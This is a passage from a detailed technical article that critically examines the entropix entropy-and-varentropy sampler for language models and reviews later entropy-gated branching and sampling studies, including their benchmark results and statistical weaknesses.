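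A model with no reliable information about the designer could therefore trigger any of three rules, depending on the shape of its distribution over surnames. Only one of them prompts reflection. If the sampler writes "Hal" under either of the other two, the adaptive rule applies to the next tokens, "vor" and "sen", and almost certainly completes the name "Halvorsen".

### Rivals, forks and long tails

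The README likens high varentropy to "forks in the path" that lead to very different destinations. The accompanying diagram assigns "branch" to low entropy with high varentropy. Kellogg takes this to mean that the model is certain for now but could easily go wrong a few tokens later, so it should try several paths and compare them.

But an even fork has no varentropy, so two rival answers with a probability of 50% each come under the adaptive rule. *The Mathematical Properties of Varentropy*, a page of derivations, proves that varentropy is zero only when all the possible outcomes are equally likely (a single certain outcome is a special case). For distributions with two levels of probability, *The Mathematical Properties of Varentropy* gives

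V = α(1 − α) [log((1 − α)/α) − log(N/M)]²

where M tokens share a probability of α equally and N tokens share the rest.

By this formula, when one token has a probability of 80%, the varentropy exceeds the "branch" rule's threshold of 5 bits squared only if at least 13 equally likely tokens share the remaining 20%. If the thresholds are in nats, at least 67 are needed. An uneven split of the 20% also requires many tokens. Reeb and Wolf's result on the distribution that maximises varentropy implies that no distribution over 12 or fewer tokens can exceed 5 bits squared, so the rule never applies to a choice between a few options.

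A similar mistake appears in *Detecting when LLMs are uncertain*, a copy of a discussion on the technology forum Hacker News. A commenter says that when a model knows the answer but could phrase it several ways, as with a set of synonyms, entropy is low and varentropy is high. But four equally likely synonyms have an entropy of 2 bits and a varentropy of zero. If one synonym is much more likely than the other three, varentropy is higher but still far below 5.

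The "branch" rule is also poorly named. It adjusts the sampling settings and continues with a single token, as described in the walk-through. Talianu's *EntropixLab*, a version with a graphical interface, more accurately calls the corresponding rule "SAMPLE".

The difference matters because exploring an unlikely token is less risky if the program can compare the result with an alternative. If top-k keeps 40 tokens and no other cut-off applies, a sampler choosing between the 80% favourite and its 1,024 unlikely alternatives picks one of the alternatives about 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. At the rule's maximum temperature of 1.5, this rises to 13%, or to 19% if zero agreement extends the list to 60 tokens. Each alternative originally had a probability of about 0.02%. Without a second path, the sampler cannot check whether the unlikely token was a good choice, and it cannot go back.

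Varentropy at temperature 1 is the rate at which entropy rises with temperature, so the "branch" rule tends to raise the temperature where a small increase has a large effect. When the reflection rule has already inserted its token, it raises the temperature of a nearly flat distribution, where temperature has very little effect.

### How flat a distribution has to be to prompt reflection

The reflection rule requires an entropy above 3 and a varentropy below 0.1. If entropy is measured in bits, at least nine equally likely tokens are needed to exceed the entropy threshold, because eight have an entropy of exactly 3 bits. If it is measured in nats, at least 21 are needed.

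Low varentropy is harder to achieve than the count suggests. If half the candidates are each twice as likely as each of the others, the varentropy is (2/3) × (1/3) × 1², or 0.22 bits squared, however many candidates there are. In nats squared it is 0.107, which is still slightly above the limit. A thin tail of unlikely tokens can also rule out reflection. If nine tokens share 99.9% of the probability equally and 100 others share the remaining 0.1%, the varentropy is 0.18 bits squared.

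Softmax gives every token some probability, so every real distribution has a tail. Names, dates and numbers also differ in how common they are, and a model with no information about a particular case will probably still give the common ones more probability. The reflection rule may therefore apply rarely, even when the model is very uncertain. A position with the mean values for the reversed Declaration of Independence, an entropy of 6.33 nats and a varentropy of 8.63 nats squared, would trigger "resample" rather than reflection.

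The README describes low varentropy as confidence about the general shape of what comes next, even if the details are unclear. A related problem is that this description could fit a distribution over nine synonyms, but the distribution over surnames for the bridge's designer has the same low varentropy, even though the surname is the detail the reader needs.

### Varentropy as a slope

Kellogg compares uncertainty to standing on a hill. Entropy measures the model's uncertainty at its current position, and varentropy is the slope, which points "downhill" towards a token that leads to lower entropy.

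Varentropy is the slope of entropy against temperature. It is a single non-negative number, so it can't give a direction towards any token, and it doesn't depend on what text would follow each candidate.

To find which candidate leads to the lowest entropy, a program would have to add each one to the text, run the model again and measure the new entropy. With five candidates, it would have to evaluate five texts at every position where it looks ahead. The candidate with the lowest resulting entropy might still lead to a false statement. In the bridge example, writing "Hal" reduces the entropy from 5 bits to 0.29 at the next position because the model has already chosen an invented name.

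A practitioner in the Hacker News discussion objected more generally to the project's information theory and called the four-part diagram "absolutely silly". The main complaint was that entropix claims to estimate the entropy of whole sequences. This is a fairer criticism of the intuitions than of the code, because the descriptions of forks and slopes depend on information about later text, while the quoted rules use only the distribution at one position. The same commenter expected the sampler to reduce the variety of a model's output. The adaptive rule probably does, but a temperature of 2 increases it.

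### Later versions and adaptations

The README treats this sampler as a first version. It mentions a more sophisticated sampler in a separate line of development, the "frog branch", and announces a split into two projects. One would run small models on a single consumer graphics card or an Apple computer, with a simpler sampler for experiments. The other would run models with up to 405 billion parameters on large servers, with the more sophisticated sampler, which would need "heavy tuning". The README also mentions a possible third project for reinforcement learning.

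Other developers changed the rules themselves. Kellogg mentions one adaptation that replaces them with reinforcement learning and several that try other schemes, including lookahead. Talianu's version lets users tune the weights of the attention measures and the boundaries between the rules for each model.

Such tuning seems necessary, since the developer of the speech version found that the thresholds had to be set separately for each model and that the measures didn't seem consistent enough to rely on. Speech also has no equivalent of a token that prompts reflection. In November 2024, Kellogg's thread on *Entropix* compared plots of entropy against varentropy for two models. The points for Qwen 2.5 7B Coder formed fairly clear curves, while those for Llama 3.1 8B were more scattered. Kellogg concluded that entropix suited the Qwen model better.

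Those curves may come from positions where two tokens compete. As the split between them goes from one-sided to even, the entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the varentropy rises to 0.914 and returns to zero. Plotting many such positions would produce an arch. A clear arch would then show that many of the model's choices are between only two plausible tokens, and none of those choices would trigger the "branch" rule.

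A later forum post, *cybernetic entropy control*, describes entropix as "open-loop rule switching", meaning that it selects settings without checking whether they have the desired effect. The author replaced the rules with a feedback controller, which repeatedly measures the difference between the current entropy and a target, then adjusts the temperature and a cut-off for unlikely tokens. Adjusting the temperature complicates the control because temperature itself changes the entropy being regulated.

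The author reports an improvement on mathematics problems, with the best of nine versions solving 127 out of 200, compared with 120 without a controller. However, seven of the other versions solved fewer than 120, and chance could easily produce a difference of seven problems. Feedback solves the problem of settings that have no effect, but it still needs a target, and low entropy is a useful target only if it is associated with correct answers.

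### The case for switching strategies

Kellogg concedes that the rules are "a fairly crude set of heuristics" and sees the contribution as a framework in which a program uses the model's own signals to switch between existing techniques. A setting that lowers performance when used throughout a text may still help at a particular kind of position. For example, developers normally reject a high temperature if it lowers the average score on a benchmark, but a program that switches could use it at only a few positions.

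This argument is reasonable and doesn't depend on the particular thresholds. Other researchers have proposed similar designs. *Cautious Next Token Prediction* (2025) describes a method that samples more trial continuations when the model's confidence is lower. Its authors, who learned about entropix only after releasing their paper, call it "general and elegant". *Entropy-informed Decoding*, by Evans, Ganesh and Ardon, likewise uses the model's uncertainty to decide how much computation to use. Unlike the October 2024 rules, both designs can devote extra computation to alternatives before choosing one.

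The framework also allows other actions. One supporter in the Hacker News discussion suggested trying a rule that makes the model decline to answer. That would suit missing facts better than a higher temperature, which would only widen the choice of invented surnames. According to the same discussion, OpenAI's interface at the time could return log-probabilities but didn't let a program follow several candidates or insert a token partway through, so this kind of switching requires a model that the user can run directly.

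In the same discussion, an entropix contributor defends the method with the example of multiplying 1274 by 8275. A model that is unsure of the product still writes an answer, even though it needs to work through more steps first. The contributor argues that models already compute something like certainty and that entropix just takes it into account when choosing tokens.

The October rules wouldn't necessarily help with this problem. Suppose the model is choosing the next digit of the product. If all ten digits are equally likely, the entropy is 3.32 bits and the reflection rule applies, but if entropy is measured in nats, it is only 2.30, which is too low for the rule to apply. If one digit has a probability of 40% and the other nine share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.87 bits and the varentropy is 1.60, so the adaptive rule applies. If that rule keeps the most probable of five draws,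 the model writes the most probable digit 92% of the time without any further working.

Inserting the reflection token whenever entropy exceeded 2.5 bits, regardless of varentropy, would catch both cases, but it would also interrupt ordinary sentences wherever six or more next words were equally good. Better thresholds can correct the mismatch between the rules and their stated purpose. They can't separate high entropy caused by a digit the model hasn't computed from high entropy caused by having several suitable words.

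## What entropix claimed and what was tested

The entropix sampler could improve a model's answers even though its thresholds don't match their stated purpose. Finding out whether it does requires an experiment. The project attracted a large following in the autumn of 2024 based on examples, while its supporters were still waiting for benchmarks.

### The 9.9 and 9.11 demonstration

The best-known example was a screenshot xjdr posted of a one-billion-parameter model answering whether 9.9 or 9.11 is larger, a question many much bigger models got wrong at the time. Kellogg, who wrote about the screenshot on 10 October, suggests that the numbers look like software versions, and version 9.11 comes after version 9.9.

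The small model added 0.1 to each number, got 10 and 9.21, and concluded that 9.9 was larger. The method is strange but valid, because adding the same amount to two numbers doesn't change which is larger.

Kellogg took the screenshot as a sign that the model was outperforming others 10 or 100 times its size. But the screenshot shows one answer to a question with two possible answers, so a coin toss would be right half the time. Even if ordinary sampling were right in only 20% of attempts, five attempts would have a 67% chance of producing at least one right answer, and a right answer is the one people share. A fair test would run several hundred pairs of decimals with and without entropix. It would also need pairs such as 9.9 and 9.95, where the longer number is larger, so that a model couldn't succeed by always picking the shorter one.

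### From October to December 2024

The newsletter AI News (2024), covering 4 to 7 October, described entropix as potentially the most promising of the open attempts to reproduce o1. Like entropix, the others did not use reinforcement learning, and most relied on prompting or fine-tuning.

By 20 October, Kellogg had counted ten people who had contributed code and about 16 more with contributions awaiting review. Pierre-Carl Langlais, a co-founder of the AI company Pleias, had already run the sampler on a model with only 360 million parameters. When Durner asked him whether the hype was real, Langlais replied that entropix "definitely needs more testing", but he thought that making tiny models more stable without losing their creativity was the right goal.

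The *Entropix* README dates from around this time. It opens with an apology for the state of the code, which xjdr had left for other work, and a request that contributors wait until the project has split into its two promised repositories. It also mentions a first set of evaluations that xjdr had not yet finished, and the announcement ends with the claim that "the initial eval results look incredible". The README gives no scores, benchmarks or baseline.

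The split remains a plan in the README, and the repository's page lists no releases. The same GitHub account has a later project, llmri, which Kellogg used for the November plots of Qwen and Llama. Those plots show how clear each model's curves are, not how many answers it got right. Another developer's modified copy of *Entropix* has a dashboard for plotting responses. Tools like these help people see what the sampler is doing, but they can't show whether it improves the model's answers.

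Searches found no published evaluation of entropix by xjdr or by the people who adapted the code. Kellogg describes a chart posted on X that showed large gains on many benchmarks over "some unspecified baseline", and mentions a separate implementation whose results agreed. Without knowing the baseline, nobody can tell whether the gains came from the sampler, the prompt or a badly chosen temperature. Thariq, who wrote a widely read explainer that October, cautioned that there had been no large-scale evaluation.

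Kellogg saw the early enthusiasm as a strength, since collaboration normally has to wait for results that others can replicate. Kellogg also advised readers not to take the benchmarks too seriously when they arrived, because the method could still improve a lot. That's a reasonable defence of an unfinished project if it scores badly, but it's no reason to expect that it will score well.

In December, *Entrapix* (Kellogg, 2024) proposed a different use for the same signal, in which a program treats high uncertainty as an error to be handled outside the model. The first use was in an app for people who write themselves notes and a few hours later can't work out what they meant. If the model is highly uncertain about a note, the app asks the user to clarify it. Kellogg expected that other programs would more often respond by searching for more information. The user or a search may supply a fact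 that the model lacks, which changing the temperature can't do. A false alarm leads only to an unnecessary question, though too many of those would make the app tiresome.

### Objections and replies on Hacker News

Contributors and critics joined the Hacker News discussion of 25 October, *Detecting when LLMs are uncertain*. Besides the complaint about information theory, the critics raised several objections that an evaluation could have tested.

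One commenter argued that neural networks are often confidently wrong, so the entropy of the logits can mislead. Someone replied that base models are fairly well calibrated and that RLHF makes them less so. Evidence from GPT-4 supports this reply, but the original objection still applies to a sampler meant for chat assistants. The README gives instructions for downloading both the base and instruction-tuned versions of its one-billion-parameter Llama model, so running the same test on both would have shown how much post-training mattered.

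Another objection was that "uncertainty" covers several different situations. A question may be meaningless, the model may lack the information, or the experts may agree that nobody knows. Someone replied that a model could first detect that it was in one of these situations and then reflect on which one. The October rules don't do this, since they pick a response from the shape of the distribution, and all three situations can produce the same shape.

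A third criticism was based on the "bitter lesson", Rich Sutton's argument that general methods that use more computation tend to beat ones built on human ingenuity. The entropix contributor replied that the sampler only uses what the model has already computed. This is true of the entropy but not of the thresholds, which people chose by hand.

The practitioner who had called the four-part diagram silly also complained of seeing little beyond hype, and wanted much better performance before being convinced. A more sympathetic commenter agreed that the specific method might not be right and that it needed many evaluations.

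### A feedback controller on 200 problems

The closest later test is of the feedback controller, which a hobbyist built in response to entropix. It checks whether adjusting the sampler in response to token entropy improves answers, but it doesn't test entropix itself, because the controller doesn't use varentropy and never inserts a token.

The model was Qwen3.5 2B, compressed to run on a consumer graphics card. It could generate up to 4,096 tokens for each of 200 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The baseline used a temperature of 0.7 and a min-p of 0.05. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. In the interest-rate example, a min-p of 0.2 would set the cut-off at 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and remove "hold".

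The controller changed either both settings or only min-p to keep the entropy at a target. The simplest version, a PID controller, responds to the current error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. The fourth-order version also responds to the error's acceleration. The baseline solved 120 problems, and the table shows how many each controlled version solved.

| Controller | Target 0.3, both settings | Target 0.1, both settings | Target 0.1, min-p only |
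|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 109 | 115 | 121 |
| Fourth-order | 104 | 109 | 127 |
| Fourth-order, acceleration weight doubled | 100 | 116 | 106 |

The author presents the 127 as an improvement of about 3% from an untuned system, with room for much more. However, an accuracy of 60% measured on 200 problems has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.035

or 3.5 percentage points, which is the whole of the reported gain. The other score has an error of about the same size, so if the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is 4.9 points.

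Picking the best of nine versions also inflates the score. If the controller had no effect and every version had a true accuracy of 60%, scores would average 120 problems correct, with a standard deviation of 6.9. The best of nine independent runs would then average about 130, and there would be a roughly 82% chance of at least one run reaching 127. Scores on the same problems are correlated, which would lower the expected best score a little, but 127 is still about what we would expect from a controller with no effect.

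The nine versions averaged 112, eight below the baseline. The baseline is a single run with an error of about seven problems, so this gap doesn't prove that the controller is harmful. But all six versions that changed the temperature did worse than the baseline, and the author now recommends leaving the temperature unchanged.

If both runs used the same problems, comparing them problem by problem would be more informative. Suppose the controller corrected 27 wrong answers but made 20 right ones wrong. That net gain of seven could easily be due to chance. A split of eight to one would give the same net gain but be fairly good evidence of an effect.

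A reliable test would have needed little extra equipment. Detecting a true gain of 3.5 points four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 3,000 problems for each setting if the runs are independent. The author's graphics card got through 200 in about an hour, so each setting would take about 15 hours. The author acknowledges that the sample was small and came from a single dataset.

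### What happened to min-p

Min-p shows that a sampler can be popular, pass peer review and still lack good evidence. The 2024 paper that introduced it reported better quality and diversity than older samplers. It was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. *Turning Down the Heat* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined the paper's evidence and concluded that it didn't support the claims.

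The min-p paper's human evaluation compared min-p with two baselines, but the published analysis left out one baseline, which accounted for a third of the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on the full data, comparing min-p with each baseline on quality and diversity at three temperatures. They focused on the settings meant to produce diverse text because the min-p team had called the others experimental. Five tests favoured min-p at the 5% level. Because some of the 12 tests may pass by chance, they also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 12. Only one result, at a temperature of 3, remained significant.

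They then tested the samplers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The sweep covered nine models, each before and after post-training, with 31 temperatures and three random seeds. Min-p, top-p and top-k each had six further settings. This sweep and a second one took about 6,000 hours in total on data-centre graphics processors.

A sampler tested with more settings is more likely to get a high score by luck, so they compared the samplers at equal numbers of settings. For every N from 1 to 100, they drew N settings at random for each sampler and took the best score, then repeated this 150 times and averaged the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others.

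The min-p team objected that the sweep had used a prompt format suited only to Llama models. Schaeffer and colleagues had taken that format from the team's public notebook, but they reran everything with the standard one. Min-p then scored higher on two of 12 models, and the other results were nearly identical. The min-p team also ran a new human evaluation, in which min-p beat the baselines only in conditions where all the samplers did worse than at some other settings.

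In another of the original comparisons, where a language model judged creative writing, min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain temperature sampling. Min-p and top-p each had two win rates, but only the higher one was published for min-p (52.01%) and only the lower one for top-p (50.07%). The unreported scores put top-p ahead, 50.43% to 50.14%.

The paper had also cited 54,000 GitHub repositories as users of min-p, and reviewers praised that figure as evidence of the method's value. The figure came from a search for "min-p" that returned many false matches, and the team withdrew it. Even a correct count would have shown only that many people had tried min-p or included it as an option. Similarly, the number of contributors to entropix shows only how many people worked on it.

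Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that all samplers may perform about equally well after equal tuning, but they say this needs more research. This is a useful default assumption for entropix because its October rules contain 22 adjustable numbers, not counting the adaptive rule's scoring weights. Someone who tunes that many numbers on the test problems can easily find a combination that looks good. A fair comparison requires tuning on separate problems and giving the baseline as many tuning attempts.

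### Comparisons that would have tested entropix

A single score for entropix against ordinary sampling would leave several explanations open. The comparisons below would separate them.

| Compare entropix with | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling and greedy choice, with the same prompt and equal tuning | Whether the sampler helps at all |
| The adaptive rule applied to every token | Whether the gain comes only from choosing probable tokens more often |
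| The same rules based on entropy alone | Whether varentropy adds anything |
| Ordinary sampling with the same amount of computation | Whether the gain comes only from writing more text |
| The same interventions at random positions | Whether the timing matters |

A hosted demo of *Entropix* had a default prompt with instructions to include moments of doubt, reflection and self-correction, so these behaviors in an answer could come more from the prompt than from the sampler.

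The amount of computation matters because a reflection token can lengthen the answer, and working through more steps often helps with mathematics. *Cautious Next Token Prediction* reports that trying several continuations where entropy is high raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on 200 MATH problems from 41.5% to 47.1%, with run-to-run variation of 1 to 2 points, but used three times as many tokens. Beam search with five beams reached 48.0% with five times as many.

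The random-position test, which makes the same number of interventions as entropix but at random positions, is the most direct test of entropy as a warning sign. Suppose ordinary sampling solves 40% of problems and entropix solves 46%. If random interventions gave 45%, nearly all the gain would come from the interventions themselves, and a program could get most of it without calculating entropy. If they gave only 41%, most of the gain would come from choosing when to intervene.

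However, comparing entropix with random positions could overstate its benefit, because a temperature of 2 may do serious damage where the model was almost certain of the right token. A stricter comparison would choose randomly among positions above some modest entropy, such as 1 bit. If entropix still performed better, that would be some evidence that its particular thresholds help.

All of this would need several random seeds and a few thousand problems, which would have to include factual questions as well as mathematics to test the claim about hallucination. Wrong answers and refusals would have to be counted separately. Otherwise, a sampler that made the model decline more questions would look the same as one that made it more accurate on the questions it attempted.

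## Branching at uncertain tokens: Entropy-Gated Branching

The sixth assumption is that changing how a model picks its words when it is uncertain improves the text. No published evaluation of entropix tests this, but several later projects tested related methods against proper baselines. These methods follow several continuations from an uncertain token, or go back and retry from one, whereas the entropix rule named "branch" draws a single token.

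### Rolling back to the first uncertain token

Li, Callanan and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed comparison in *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning*, which appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026. The method in an earlier version from March 2025, *Entropy-Aware Branching for Improved Mathematical Reasoning*, branched where entropy and varentropy were both high and used a larger model to choose between the branches. The final version still plots varentropy, but its branching rule uses only entropy.

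Entropy-Gated Branching modifies a form of beam search that works on reasoning steps, each usually a line or paragraph. The standard version keeps K partial solutions and generates W continuations of each at every step. A separate model trained to score solution steps, called a process reward model, ranks all K × W candidates, and the search keeps the best K.

The gated version starts by writing one continuation of each partial solution. If the entropy exceeds a threshold at any token, the program goes back to the first such token, discards everything from there on and writes W continuations from that point. If U of the K partial solutions contain an uncertain token,

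number of candidates = K + (W − 1)U

The experiments used K = W = 4, so beam search ranks 16 candidates at every step. The gated version ranks 7 when one partial solution is uncertain and 4 when none is.

### What the gate adds to the verifier

Li and colleagues tested six Qwen3 and Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on questions from three mathematics tests and from mock exams for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each final answer was correct.

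The process reward model, or verifier, has 7 billion parameters, which makes it larger than four of the six models it was used with. Comparing the method with a single unaided answer therefore mixes the benefit of the gate with the benefits of a second model and extra attempts. Beam search with the same verifier is a much fairer baseline. The table shows average accuracy over the six models, in per cent.

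| Test | One answer | Majority vote of 16 | Beam search with verifier | Entropy-Gated Branching with verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFA Level I | 52.1 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| CFA Level II | 41.0 | 47.4 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| AIME | 9.3 | 12.4 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| MATH-500 | 56.4 | 64.7 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 80.8 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Average | 46.8 | 52.5 | 54.1 | 55.4 |

Entropy-Gated Branching beats a single answer by 8.6 percentage points in accuracy. Li and colleagues report this as an average gain of 18.4% relative to the starting accuracy, though their abstract gives 22.6%. Beam search improves on a single answer by 7.3 points, so the gate adds 1.3. Even a majority vote, which uses no verifier, improves on it by 5.7 points.

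Almost all of the gate's improvement over beam search comes from CFA Level II and MATH-500. All six models scored higher on CFA Level II with the gate than with beam search. The scores are consistent with a set of 176 questions, which would make the gains 2 to 15 questions per model.

Some of the differences are small, as on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. The next table converts the AIME percentages into problems solved, out of the 90 in the test set.

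| Model | One answer | Beam search | Entropy-Gated Branching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 19 | 16 or 17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 17 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 10 | 10 |

Over all six models, the gate solved two or three more problems than beam search in 540 attempts. The exact difference is unclear because the published 18.60% for Qwen3-4B doesn't correspond to a whole number of problems out of 90.

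The speedup is more convincing than the gain in accuracy. Li and colleagues report that the gated version ran 31% to 75% faster than beam search. Matching beam search's accuracy with less computation is useful, even if the gain in accuracy turns out to be noise.

The choice of verifier can matter more than the gate. For Llama 3.2 1B, switching the verifier to another process reward model lowered beam search's average accuracy on four tests from 46.1% to 42.8%. The gate reduced accuracy by 0.5 points with the first verifier and raised it by 1.7 with the second. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gate raised accuracy with both verifiers, by 2.6 and 2.8 points.

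Letting a model reason for longer can improve its score more than branching does. On CFA Level II, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7% with a single short solution and 61.4% with Entropy-Gated Branching. With its long reasoning mode on, it scored 68.8% without branching and 73.0% with it. Long reasoning with branching took about 280 seconds on average, compared with about 60 for branching over short solutions.

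### Choosing the threshold

Li and colleagues tried seven thresholds for the gate, from 0.5 to 4 bits, and describe a broad range of safe settings. But at 0.5 bits, the three Qwen models scored 8 to 13 points below beam search on MATH-500. A low threshold makes the program roll back after very few tokens, so the verifier may have had to rank fragments too short to judge.

They may also have tuned the threshold on the test questions. The paper describes the threshold results as coming from separate validation sets. However, 23 of the 24 beam search and majority vote scores listed beside them are identical to the main test results, and nearly all the CFA Level II scores again fit 176 questions. Tuning on the test questions would have given the gated version an advantage, because beam search had no threshold to tune. That could account for some or all of a 1.3-point gain.

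### Mistakes at entropy spikes

To justify the gate, Li and colleagues examined 50 high-entropy spikes and found that 39 (78%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 65% to 87%) led to a flawed reasoning step. They give no error rate for steps without a spike, so the 78% is hard to interpret.

Suppose the 50 spikes came from solutions with 1,000 steps in total, and each spike belonged to a different step. A step with a spike would be nearly eight times as likely to be flawed as a step without one if 10% of the other 950 steps were flawed, but only 1.3 times as likely if 60% were. The 60% figure is plausible for a weak model. Llama 3.2 1B, which wrote the paper's example solution, gets about 70% of CFA Level I questions wrong, and later steps often build on an earlier mistake.

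The count also leaves out mistakes that occur without a spike. In the first case above, 134 steps would be flawed, and spikes would coincide with only 39 of them, or 29%.

The comparison in *EAGER* (Scalena, Zotos and colleagues, 2026) includes problems without large spikes. The researchers sampled 32 solutions to each problem from Qwen3 4B, on five tests of mathematics, science and coding. For each solution, they averaged the highest 0.1% of its token entropies. This peak had a correlation of −0.55 with the share of the 32 solutions that were correct, so higher peaks went with more failures. A straight-line relationship with peak entropy accounts for 30% of the variation in success (the square of the correlation). Peak entropy therefore helps predict which problems are hard, but the correlation doesn't show that the mistakes occur at the peaks.

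### Branching at random tokens

Li and colleagues did not compare their method with branching equally often at random tokens. Beam search branches at the start of each step, so the gated method could outperform it simply by being able to branch mid-step, even if choosing tokens by entropy were no better than choosing them at random.

He, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Think Twice Before You Write*, did include a random control. Their program writes a complete solution and, if it rejects that solution, restarts from one of the tokens with the highest entropy. For comparison, they restarted from random tokens under the same limits. They used altered versions of school word problems (GSM8K) and of problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC). The last column shows how much of the improvement over the first attempt they also got with random restarts.

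| Model | Problems | First attempt | Random restarts | High-entropy restarts | Share of the gain from random restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 75.3% | 85.3% | 99.2% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AMC | 42.7% | 92.7% | 98.3% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 79.5% | 94.5% | 99.4% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | AMC | 43.2% | 87.6% | 91.9% | 91% |

Restarting at high-entropy tokens did better in all four cases, so the choice of token mattered. But in three of the four, at least three-quarters of the gain came simply from trying again.

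The scores are suspiciously high. The paper describes a stopping rule based on entropy at the end of the reasoning, but it also mentions correctness checks on finished answers and counts the attempts needed "before success". If those checks used the reference answers, 99.2% is the share of problems for which at least one attempt was right, and a user without the answers couldn't expect that accuracy. The comparison between random and high-entropy restarts would still be informative, because both would have used the same checks.

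At the uncertain position, the restart takes the most probable token and then samples the rest as usual, whereas the entropix sampler often raises the temperature at such positions.

### Filtering out words like "the"

*Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also compares its method with random branching. The method splits a solution repeatedly until there are 20 complete versions. High entropy alone doesn't trigger a split; a second condition must also be met, because entropy can be high at words such as "the" and "it", where the model is only unsure how to build the sentence.

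The second condition is that attention must also be high. At an uncertain position, the program takes the most probable candidate token and finds the largest attention weight between it and any earlier token. It branches only if this weight is above a threshold. Wei and colleagues set both thresholds at the 80th percentile, so about a fifth of tokens pass the entropy test. The attention filter is meant to separate uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about content with little computation, but they didn't test the method without it, so its contribution is unknown.

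They compared the tree with 20 independent solutions on seven tests, using three Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. They measured pass@20, the share of problems for which at least one of the 20 solutions is correct. The tree did better in 15 of the 21 combinations of model and test, worse in two and the same in four, with an average gain of about two percentage points. The largest gain was on the 2025 AIME, where the 7-billion-parameter model solved 11 of the 30 problems with the tree and seven with independent solutions.

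On MATH-500, branching at random tokens did significantly worse than branching at tokens selected by entropy, with the same probability of branching. This supports using entropy to choose where to branch, at least for one model and one test.

But pass@20 measures whether at least one of 20 answers is right, and a user still has to work out which one. More varied answers can also raise the score even if each is no more likely to be right. On a question with four options, 20 random guesses include the right one 99.7% of the time.

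The tree barely improved the detection of wrong answers. Wei and colleagues calculated the entropy of the 20 final answers and used it to predict errors. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the average AUROC was 0.718 with the tree and 0.712 with independent solutions.

### Saving computation on easy problems

Scalena and colleagues use the same signal in their method, EAGer, mainly to save computation. EAGer starts with one solution and splits it in two whenever the entropy of the 20 most probable tokens reaches a threshold, up to 32 solutions. One copy continues with the most probable token and the other with the second most probable. Copies share the text before the split, and an easy problem may never trigger a split, so EAGer generates far fewer tokens than it would if it always sampled 32 solutions.

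The table compares this basic version with 32 independent solutions on the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME. In each pair of numbers, independent sampling comes first.

| Model | Solved by at least one solution | Solved by majority vote | Tokens used by EAGer, relative to independent sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM 3B | 16 → 13 | 0 → 7 | 36% |
| Qwen3 4B | 24 → 23 | 21 → 21 | 47% |
| DeepSeek 8B | 24 → 22 | 20 → 18 | 36% |
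| GPT-oss 20B | 27 → 28 | 25 → 24 | 50% |

With the three larger models, EAGer cuts computation by roughly half or more but solves one or two fewer problems. A second version uses some of the saved computation on problems that reached the limit of 32. With the larger models, it solved 24, 24 and 28 problems, at least as many as independent sampling, while using 41% to 60% of the tokens.

Scalena and colleagues report gains of up to 12% without access to the right answers and 37% with it. Both are relative gains for SmolLM, which went from 16 problems solved to 18 without the answers and 22 with them. The version that gained 37% uses the right answers to find the problems it has failed, which makes sense in training but isn't possible when a user asks a new question. SmolLM's baseline was also unusually weak because the model often got stuck repeating "The answer is". When the temperature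 was raised from 0.6 to 0.9, independent sampling solved 19 problems, although it used more tokens.

These experiments also bear on the fifth assumption, that one threshold works across models and tasks. For Qwen3 4B, Scalena and colleagues chose a threshold from ten example problems and repeated the selection 30 times, using problems from three sources. They got the same threshold 27 times, so one threshold may well work across tasks for a given model. Thresholds don't carry over between models, however. On the 2025 AIME, raising the threshold from 2.0 to 2.2 cut the average number of solutions from 18 to 3 for Qwen3 4B, but only from 31 to 30 for GPT-oss 20B.

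### How many branches to follow

The methods above either branch or don't. Evans and colleagues, who cite both entropix and Li and colleagues, argue that the number of branches should grow with entropy. Their method, EDEN, follows

B = max(1, ⌊Bₘₐₓ × H / log |V|⌋)

branches, where |V| is the size of the vocabulary, Bₘₐₓ is the largest number allowed and the brackets mean rounding down. Dividing by log |V|, the highest possible entropy, puts H on a scale from 0 to 1.

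The argument treats each token as a choice between candidates whose value the program can only estimate. More computation makes the estimates more accurate. Let Δ be the gap in value between the best candidate and its closest rival. To keep the chance of a wrong choice below δ, the computation m has to satisfy

m ≥ (C/Δ²) × ln(e^H/δ)

where C is a constant, H is in nats and e^H is roughly the number of plausible candidates. With two equally likely candidates and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 3.7. With 32, it is 6.5, so the step needs about 1.75 times as much computation if the gap is the same. If the gap is also half as large, it needs seven times as much.

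Evans and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a fixed amount of computation produces better results if uncertain steps get more of it. They assume that the gap shrinks steadily as entropy rises, which is doubtful because entropy doesn't determine the gap. Two tokens with a probability of 50% each have an entropy of 1 bit and are exactly tied. In the earlier long-tailed example, the entropy is 2.72 bits, yet the leading token is more than 4,000 times as likely as any other. If the probabilities reflect the candidates' value, the step with the lower entropy is the harder choice. Varentropy would distinguish the two cases, but EDEN doesn't use it.

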